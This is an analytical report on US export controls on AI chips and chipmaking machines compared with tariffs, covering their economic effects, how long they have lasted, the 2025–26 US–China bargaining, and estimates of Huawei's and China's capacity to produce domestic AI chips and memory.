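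Sellers of chipmaking machines even gained for a time. Three of the leading toolmakers increased their sales faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), reporting on CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. This was probably because Chinese companies expected further controls and bought early. By late 2024 they were struggling to use all the machines they had bought, and toolmakers expected orders to fall. Such stockpiling makes a control look less costly to suppliers at first and delays the shortage the control is meant to cause.

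### Why the decoupling model gives a much larger loss

Long estimated that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales, or 24% of their worldwide total, in the first year after a complete break with China. That share is nearly three times the 8.6% revenue loss in the New York Fed study, but the two figures measure different things. China bought $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them, which comes to $77 billion. Long assumed that the companies would lose all of these sales and sell nothing extra elsewhere, so the figure is the total they sell to China, not an estimate of how they would respond to losing that market.

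About $20 billion of the $77 billion is memory chips and $10 billion is analog chips, which go into products such as cars and phones. In Long's mildest scenario, only sales to listed Chinese companies are banned, and American firms lose $7.7 billion, or 2.4% of their sales. This figure is also an assumption, since Long sets the loss at a tenth of the Chinese market.

The $130 billion fall in share values in the New York Fed study is not directly comparable with Long's $77 billion. Long's figure is one year of sales, while a share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years.

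In the model, American companies keep spending 17.7% of their revenue on research, so a complete break reduces that spending by about $14 billion a year. Schumacher's results show how much a growing market can outweigh such an effect. Companies can also usually sell refused AI chips to other buyers, which is much less true of ordinary car chips. Still, Long mainly worries that foreign rivals would invest their extra revenue and catch up over five or ten years, and none of the company studies covers a long enough period to test that.

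### What happened to the Chinese companies

In 2006 the United States proposed controls on 77 types of product with both civilian and military uses. After public comments and a review, it dropped 18 and put the other 59 under a 2007 rule that restricted sales to China for military purposes. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had been importing the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

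The affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by about 90%. Their imports of the same products from the whole world fell by about 55%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost American supply. The fall lasted for years. By contrast, Brazil and China fully replaced the sales they lost to American tariffs in 2025. This is some of the best statistical evidence that a refusal to sell can be harder to get around than a tariff, although the products and years differed.

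However, imports would also fall if the firms had switched to Chinese suppliers, and customs data can't show whether they switched or went without. The firms' total sales fell by only 3.4%, which suggests that most found some way to cope.

They also did more research. Their patent applications rose by 65% in fields related to the controlled products and by 42% in other fields. Among Chinese companies that made controlled products and sold them to affected firms, related patent applications more than quadrupled, but from a low base: they rose from about 2 to 9 a year for every hundred companies. The researchers had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, so some may have won the affected firms as customers only after 2007, because they had already developed better products.

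The results for the importers are more reliable but still have weaknesses. Officials chose which products to drop partly by how easily China could buy them elsewhere, so the two groups of firms differed from the start. When the researchers matched firms by size, growth and earlier research, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Patents are also evidence that firms tried to find a substitute, but not that anyone succeeded in making one.

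Companies on the control lists found new suppliers quickly. Crosignani and colleagues estimated that listed Chinese firms formed about 50–60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable firms, and their total number of suppliers did not fall significantly. Suppliers in US-allied countries also gained, earning about 14–17% more revenue than similar companies. ASML, for example, sold more machines to listed Chinese companies until the Dutch government restricted its exports.

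A count of suppliers doesn't measure the quality of their products, and Albertson and colleagues' results suggest that many of the replacements were worse. Listed companies' revenue fell by 35% in the first year and by 82% after five years, compared with similar unlisted companies. Of the company studies, this one most strongly supports the idea that a refusal stays effective, because the damage grew over time.

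The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list had adequate financial records, and the five-year figure covers only companies added to the list before 2020. A company that moved its business to a new affiliate not on the list would also appear to shrink, even if the business as a whole was unharmed. On the other hand, the study leaves out companies that stopped reporting soon after they were added, some of which may have failed. Their absence also weakens the study's finding of no significant effect on solvency.

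The losses are far larger than the 3.4% fall in sales after the 2007 rule, probably because that rule restricted certain products for military uses, while a listing restricts nearly all American technology for one named company and may also scare off its customers.

### Short records and overlapping shocks

None of these studies follows the October 2022 chip controls for more than about two years, and the tariff studies cover less than a year of the 2025 increases. Other events also make the effects of these policies hard to isolate. For example, the United States added 204 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting factories and raising demand for electronics. Comparing companies in the same industry and year removes the effects of shocks they shared, but not the effect of a subsidy that Beijing gives a company because Washington has listed it.

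Such subsidies could raise research spending and patents even if the listing itself did not. Macchiavelli, an economist who worked on the New York Fed study, argues in *Back & Forth 5* that export controls reduce American leverage and encourage Chinese independence, but also writes that there is little or no evidence on how large this effect is. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply that the controls should be judged by whether China would have advanced faster without them. The study of the 2007 rule makes that kind of comparison for an older, milder measure, but no company study has yet done so for AI chips.

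Most of these studies measure costs to companies, which don't reliably show whether a control denies China anything. If Nvidia is barred from selling a chip to a Chinese buyer and sells it to another customer instead, its accounts show no loss, but the Chinese buyer still goes without the chip.

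## How long tariffs and chip controls have stayed in force

Company accounts cover only the first few years after a measure. The legal record goes back much further, and it doesn't show that chip controls outlast tariffs. One US tariff has lasted nearly 63 years, while the broadest tariffs of 2025 lasted about a year. The control that bans selling EUV machines to China has held since 2019, but a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies applied for six weeks before the US government suspended it.

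| Measure | Start | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tariffs** | | |
| 25% duty on light trucks | January 1964 | In force |
| Duties on Chinese goods | July 2018 | In force, with 178 product exclusions |
| Emergency tariffs on most countries | February to April 2025 | Struck down 20 February 2026 |
| 10% global tariff | 24 February 2026 | Expired 24 July 2026 |
| 10–12.5% tariffs on 60 economies | 24 July 2026 | In force; end after four years unless extended |
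| Higher tariffs on 14 economies | Proposed 25 November 2026 | Not in force |
| **Export controls** | | |
| Huawei's listing | May 2019 | In force, since tightened |
| Dutch ban on EUV machines for China | 2019 | In force |
| First controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | October 2022 | In force, since amended |
| Wider chip and machine controls | 17 November 2023 | In force, with easier licensing for some chips |
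| Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more machines | 2 December 2024 | In force |
| Worldwide chip licensing (the AI Diffusion Rule) | January 2025 | Never enforced; rescinded 19 November 2026 |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | April 2025 | In force, but licences available since summer 2025 |
| Affiliates rule | 29 September 2025 | Suspended from 10 November 2025 to 10 January 2027 |
| Easier licensing for the H200 | 15 January 2026 | In force |
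| Remote-access rule | 19 November 2026 | In force |

Most of these measures are still in force, so nobody knows how long they will last, and the truck duty began 55 years before the chip controls. These facts make it impossible to calculate a fair average for either kind. The reasons particular measures survived or ended are more informative.

### How Washington replaced the emergency tariffs

In 2025 President Trump used a 1977 emergency-powers law to tax imports from almost every country. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law doesn't allow the president to impose tariffs. Wiseman (2026) reports in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* that the government had to refund importers. Monthly tariff revenue fell 30%, from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026.

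The government stopped collecting the emergency tariffs on 24 February and began collecting a 10% global tariff the same day, according to Mondaq's *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 limits the new tariff to 150 days. When it expired in July, tariffs on 60 economies immediately replaced it. The government imposed these under Section 301 of the same act, which lets it respond to unfair trade practices, in this case a failure to keep out goods made with forced labour. The 60 economies supply about 99.4% of American imports, according to National Law Review's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs on Imports* (2026).

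For most Chinese goods, the tariffs added since 2025 stood at 20% just before the ruling, then fell to 10% and rose to 12.5%. In November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed a general rate of 20% on China, again on top of the 2018 duties. The 20% would include the existing 12.5%, as Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) explains, so the increase would be 7.5 percentage points. If the proposal goes ahead, the added tariffs will return to their level before the ruling, under a different law. Individual tariffs have not stayed in force for long, but the US has taxed Chinese imports almost without a break.

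Section 301 tariffs take longer to impose than emergency ones because officials have to investigate and hear comments first. They also have a firmer legal basis. Mondaq's *Trade Alert* (2026) notes that Congress explicitly authorised tariffs under Section 301, and that they end after four years only if nobody asks for them to continue. The 2018 duties on China have already lasted longer than that. President Biden kept them and in 2024 raised several, including the one on electric cars to 100%. A federal appeals court upheld the largest rounds in 2025. ANI's *US extends 178 China tariff exclusions to January 9* (2026) reports that the latest exclusions exempt 178 product categories for two months.

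A court can partly undo a tariff by ordering refunds, but it can't do the same for an export control, because chips that a Chinese company couldn't get in 2023 would be much less useful to it in 2026.

### Why some tariffs find defenders

The duty on light trucks began as retaliation for European taxes on American chicken. President Johnson imposed it along with duties on brandy, potato starch and dextrin. The chicken dispute is long over, and the United States later dropped the other three duties. The truck duty probably survived because it was the only one that protected a large American industry.

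Tariffs like this one concentrate the benefits and spread the costs. Suppose the duty lets three carmakers charge $1,000 more for each of the 2 million trucks they sell in a year. A buyer pays the extra $1,000 every few years and may never find out why, while the carmakers share $2 billion a year and so have a strong reason to lobby for the duty. The duty also creates new supporters, because foreign companies such as Toyota built truck factories in the United States partly to avoid it and then had little reason to want rivals' imports to become cheaper. In a trade agreement that took effect in 2012, the United States promised to phase out the duty on South Korean trucks by 2021, but it later got the date moved to 2041.

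Export controls have the opposite problem, because their costs fall on a few companies that know exactly which sales they have lost, while the benefit is a general improvement in national security. The $130 billion fall in suppliers' share values in the New York Fed study suggests how much those companies have at stake. American AI developers also benefit, since they can buy chips refused to China. But some of the biggest winners are Chinese chip designers, who have no say in US policy.

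A country that refuses to sell advanced chips may lose little overall while one of its most powerful companies loses billions, and that company will keep asking for the rule to change. This weakens one part of the claim that refusals last, which is that a country losing so little has little reason to give in. For the controls to last, the fear of China's armed forces that both American parties share has to outweigh the company's pressure year after year.

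### Machines and chips

Controls on chipmaking machines have so far been more durable. The Netherlands has never relaxed its ban on EUV exports to China. The US rules of October 2022 restricted other advanced machines along with AI chips, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own machine controls in 2023. The United States widened its machine controls in October 2023, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It tightened them again in December 2024 to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). Neither the United States nor its allies have withdrawn any of these main controls, though China can still buy many immersion machines.

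Huawei's listing has also become stricter over time. In May 2019 the United States restricted sales of American goods to the company. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC and other foreign factories from making Huawei's chips with American tools, and in 2024 it revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm keep selling to it.

Most of the controls Washington has loosened apply to finished chips. It promised licences for the H20 three months after blocking sales, and eased licensing for the H200 in January 2026. It also lifted a restriction on chip design software in July 2025, after about five weeks. The suspension of the affiliates rule is the main loosening that could also affect chipmaking machines, because some affiliates of listed Chinese companies run chip factories.

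One reason for the difference may be that lithography machines stay useful for decades, so even old ones remain worth withholding. AI chips are out of date in a few years, and each new generation lets Nvidia argue that the previous one is safe to sell. The EUV ban also depends on the Dutch government, so the US can't trade it away by itself.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, was the least durable of the chip controls. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 close allies. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, making 22 months in total, but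 never restricted a shipment.

Dropping it also caused confusion about an older requirement. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries in most other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to confirm in May 2026 that this still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

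### How a fixed limit tightens by itself

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that both had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was just over the TPP limit at about 5,000. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips so that the rule no longer covered them, and kept selling them to China with their full processing performance.

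The October 2023 rule closed that gap by dropping the test of connection speed. It covered all chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, was high. The density test stops companies from getting round the TPP limit by packing many small, powerful chips together. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of just under 2,400.

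The TPP limit of 4,800 has not changed, but it has become much stricter relative to the best American chips as they have improved, without any action from Washington. The limit was 96% of the A100's TPP, but it is about 30% of the H100's and 13% of the B200's, which is around 36,000. An unchanged 25% tariff doesn't widen the gap between what the buyer can get and what others use.

The same limit can also become less restrictive. If Chinese factories learn to make plenty of chips with a TPP of 8,000, a ban on importing anything above 4,800 no longer determines the best chip Chinese companies can get. A fixed limit therefore tightens only while American chips improve and Chinese production stays behind. The H20 was also better at running models than one would expect from its TPP, because it moved data to and from memory faster than the H100. This was a large part of why the US restricted it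 in 2025.

Automatic tightening also creates pressure to raise the limit. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second, so the H200 qualifies and the B200 doesn't. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the old limit and undid several years of tightening in one day. But the higher ceiling applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, according to the rule's summary in the Federal Register. So Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just below the ceiling, as it did with the H20.

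The remote-access rule of November 2026 limits total computing power instead of power per chip. It applies when a data centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. At full rated speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to train Grok 4. The threshold is already low for frontier training and will look lower as training runs grow. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

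### How rare earths won a truce

In April 2025, as American tariffs on Chinese goods rose above 100%, Beijing began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Licensing gave it more control than an outright ban would have. Officials could ask who would use each shipment, slow approvals until foreign factories ran short, and speed them up again without changing the rule.

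The two governments cut their tariffs in May, but the dispute over controls continued. Washington imposed the licensing requirement for design software later that month and lifted it in early July, after Beijing agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. Less than two weeks later, Washington promised licences for the H20. The American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, also linked that decision to the rare-earth talks.

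The dispute escalated again on 29 September, when BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on listed organisations to any foreign company that they own at least half of. Without such a rule, a listed company can often keep buying through a subsidiary. Ten days later Beijing announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule, which would extend its controls to some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of the value.

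Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Each side also kept a 10% tariff on the other's goods and left another 24% suspended, according to Bloomberg's *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026). In September 2026 the two countries extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The suspensions of the tariffs and the affiliates rule now expire on the same day, so in this case the export control has proved no harder to bargain away than the tariff.

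Washington kept the EUV ban and the core of the October 2022 and 2023 rules. The measures it conceded to Beijing were mostly a few weeks or months old. Companies had not yet adapted to them, and officials may have adopted some partly to have something to trade. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) finds that the government increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool in this period. A control is useful for bargaining only if the government is willing to drop it, so controls used this way are more likely to be in force only briefly.

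China also kept its April 2025 licensing system, and American officials were still complaining about rare-earth supplies in November 2026. BIS has suspended the affiliates rule but not repealed it, and can reinstate it (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026).

Fear of retaliation has not entirely stopped Washington from tightening its chip controls. The remote-access rule took effect during the truce. About a week later, Beijing extended its suspension of rare-earth controls, according to The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip*. This one case doesn't show that China will always hold back, and Beijing may have been waiting for the leaders' December summit in Miami. But it is some evidence against the idea that China can use rare earths to block every new chip control.

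### The case for selling older chips

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and case-by-case licensing followed in January. Besides meeting the volume cap and testing requirement, exporters must confirm that nobody on American blacklists will use the chips, even remotely, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

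Supporters of such sales argue that they prolong China's dependence on American technology. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes switching expensive. Each Nvidia sale may also leave Huawei with less money for research and Nvidia with more. And because China gets only older chips, American companies should stay ahead. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology without getting the best of it.

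Critics reply that China can use the chips immediately, while the United States may never be able to use China's dependence on them. The H200 has more than six times the H20's arithmetic performance, and experts who opposed the decision to allow its sale to China told Reuters that it would speed up China's military modernisation and erode the American lead. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to cut off supply, and China's hold on rare earths made that harder in 2025. Most importantly, Beijing can limit imports to the number of chips its own companies can't supply, which would fill China's shortage without taking customers from Huawei.

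The two sides predicted different outcomes if Washington offered the chips, and Beijing's response tested those predictions. In the summer of 2025, a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials urged companies not to buy it. The H200 met the same resistance in 2026. Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but by the summer hardly any Nvidia processors had reached them.

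This result is a problem for supporters of managed sales, although they can fairly say that Beijing turned the chips away because it feared the dependence they had predicted. The critics were only partly right, because the large influx of H200s they feared did not arrive.

Chinese AI developers still wanted Nvidia's chips, and many kept renting them abroad. This suited Beijing in one respect, because it gave developers computing power while leaving more of the home market to Chinese chipmakers. Renting had also already created much of the dependence that Lutnick hoped to create through sales.

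### When the remote-access rule began, and whether it will last

Reports give three dates for this rule. The press release from BIS (2026) is dated 15 November, while the agency's news page lists it under 16 November. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the issue date as 19 November. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect that day. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule's full effect on existing rentals will therefore not show until 2027.

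BIS also says that some of these rentals were already illegal. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now says this covers chips that such a company uses remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a ban that nobody had noticed for three years. According to WilmerHale, BIS applies the older requirement when, for example, a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. If BIS is right, part of the rental ban was legally in force for three years but had almost no effect.

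It is less certain that BIS has the power to regulate rentals at all. The agency had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this power, which Congress has not passed. The emergency tariffs ended over a similar question, whether a law passed for one purpose allows the government to do something else.

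However, chip controls would be harder to challenge in court than the tariffs were. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from most of the usual grounds on which companies challenge federal rules. An opponent would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The Act does not stop a president from relaxing the controls.

### Bills that would put controls into law

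Almost all American chip controls are agency rules, so the government could ease licensing for the H200 without a vote in Congress. A law that required BIS to refuse licences would be much harder to reverse, since Congress would have to change it.

The SAFE Chips Act, which a group of senators introduced in December 2025, would require BIS for 30 months to refuse licences for chips more powerful than those China could buy at the time. Congress did not pass it before the H200 decision took effect, and BIS has since issued licences that the bill would have forbidden. The MATCH Act would do something similar for chipmaking machines.

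The Chip Security Act has better prospects but would do less to make the controls permanent, because it would leave the president free to license as many chips as he likes. It would make smuggling harder by requiring companies to verify the location of advanced chips and report any diversion. Nvidia has built software that can verify location but opposes making it compulsory. Reuters reported on 26 November that the bill had gained momentum after a scandal over one of Nvidia's customers, and that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill, which was expected to pass in December.

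Any of these bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

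## How far China can replace foreign chips with its own

Acts of Congress could keep the chip controls in force for decades, but the controls would lose their effect if Chinese companies learned to make the chips themselves. China's effort to do so depends mainly on three companies. Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, now makes most of the Ascend processors. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory, is trying to produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside those processors.

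### How many chips Huawei makes

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a detailed study of Huawei's output. It estimated how many chips of each type Huawei would make that year, then converted the numbers to H100e. Estimating the number of chips is the hard step, because Huawei doesn't publish production figures. Epoch AI assumed that memory limits production and worked out how many chips Huawei could make with the memory from each source.

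| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Simpler memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |

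(Epoch AI gives the chip counts and the overall total. The totals for each row follow from the chips' ratings.)

By the same method, Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and its average chip is about a seventh as powerful, so the total computing power of its chips is a little under 4% of Nvidia's. The share reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

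Chris McGuire had reached a similar result in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. The paper makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still finds that Huawei would produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both rely on the companies' own specifications and roadmaps.

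Those specifications probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire, though its rating is 79% of the H100's. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so more of the chip's capacity goes unused.

The 950 also has a lower rating than the older 910C, probably because Huawei had to change factories. A teardown found processors from TSMC inside the 910C, and McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The 950 depends much more on SMIC.

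### The shortage of memory

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026. After that Huawei will have to rely on Chinese producers, smugglers and simpler kinds of memory.

Chinese producers have only just started making advanced AI memory. CXMT has sent chip designers samples of HBM3E, a generation that Korean companies began selling in 2024. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported in October 2026 that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, against about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like the previous generation. People familiar with the company put it three to five years behind the leading producers, according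 to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

In November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. No one had confirmed production at XMC, a smaller company that Epoch AI counts among Huawei's suppliers. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore be too high, though it isn't far from the figure in Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, which put Huawei's likely output of the 950DT this year in the low hundreds of thousands.

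The supply of Chinese HBM should improve from 2027, when CXMT plans to expand. Epoch AI uses a forecast by SemiAnalysis that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. (A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once.) Epoch AI assumes that Huawei would get only 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028, because Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers also need it. On these assumptions, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about 1% of the nearly 100 million that Nvidia would make.

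Even with twenty times as many memory wafers, Huawei would be far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI explains this by splitting Nvidia's advantage into two factors, which multiply to give the total.

| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power for each gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

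Chinese memory makers close most of the memory part of the gap, but Nvidia's processors pull further ahead of Huawei's over the same two years. If both companies kept growing at the rates these figures imply, Huawei would catch up around 2042, according to the catch-up formula.

The 1% leaves out chips that don't use HBM, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own type of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the memory in phones, partly because a photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. Phone-type memory moves data more slowly than HBM but is much easier to get. Huawei has announced a 960PR for 2027 and may use simpler memory for that too. Even 2 million such chips a year, at about 1 H100e each, would raise Huawei's output in 2028 to only about 3% of Nvidia's.

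Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. If Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM as Chinese producers could supply it in 2028, it would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on how fast its chips move data to and from memory, which often matters more than arithmetic when a model is answering users. By that measure, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. An estimate of 1% based on arithmetic therefore somewhat understates how useful the chips could be to a company that mainly wants to run models.

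Epoch AI also described an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China devotes 18 times as many wafers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100 chips, at most about four fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

### Printing circuits without EUV

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints fine circuits on older DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, with part of the pattern each time. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030, because both companies will move to denser processes.

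A Chinese EUV machine would remove the limit. *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* (Jacobs) summarises a Reuters report on a prototype that a state-backed team finished in Shenzhen in early 2025. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produces EUV light but had made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

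A machine that can make a working chip is also a long way from one that a factory can run all day. In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China could demonstrate a system once but was unlikely to have one for high-volume production within the next decade. Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never made EUV work.

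The newest public step is an EUV light source that the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited in Shanghai in autumn 2026. It produces just over 15 watts, while ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. The real gap is probably wider, because Langdao appears to measure its light where the plasma emits it, while ASML measures the light that remains further along the machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Langdao expects to need another three to five years to bring the source to market, and it would still need mirrors and the rest of the machine.

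China has gone further with DUV. A state-owned company, Aishengna, has begun making immersion machines and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. China imported roughly 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, and its own machines need more testing. For now they are mainly insurance against a wider ban. Other types of equipment are easier to replace, and the research firm Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers to increase their share of China's market for chipmaking equipment from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028, Soha reports.

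### Yield, factory capacity and packaging

Yield, the share of a factory's chips that work, falls steeply as chips get larger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, an 800-square-millimetre processor would yield 12%.

This probably explains why Huawei's 950 joins two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, while its 910C joins two of about 665. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. Each wafer would then provide about twice as much usable silicon, but the chips would be less powerful. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that SMIC's actual yield on its 7-nanometre process was about 30%, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*.

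Memory still limits Huawei more than chip-making capacity does, as a rough calculation shows. A standard wafer has room for about 140 pieces of 400 square millimetres. If 30% of them work, one wafer yields 42 good pieces, enough for 21 Ascend 950s at two pieces each. Huawei would then need a little over 4,000 wafers a month to make the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate. Outsiders know little about SMIC's factories, so estimates of China's capacity for such advanced chips vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites just under 20,000 wafers a month from the newspaper Nikkei and about 50,000 from SemiAnalysis. Even the lower figure is more than four times what Huawei would need.

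Huawei has to share SMIC's capacity with other chipmakers, though, and also needs it for phone processors. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) counts 15 companies competing for the same production lines. VnEconomy reports that the state will coordinate how new output is distributed, with the largest share going to Huawei. SMIC's limited capacity may therefore hold back Huawei's Chinese competitors more than Huawei itself.

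The plan is to raise advanced production to 100,000 wafers a month within one or two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. But SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in early 2026 that the company had bought some key machines early and couldn't yet get the equipment that goes with them, so they might not form working production lines that year. SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If engineers change a step to improve the yield, they may wait most of a year to see the result in finished chips.

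Packaging, the step that joins processors and memory, matters more to Huawei than to Nvidia because Huawei has fewer other ways to improve its chips. Huawei wants the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to be four times as powerful as the 950. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into a given area, so Huawei has to get most of the remaining improvement by putting more silicon into each package. A larger package has more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory.

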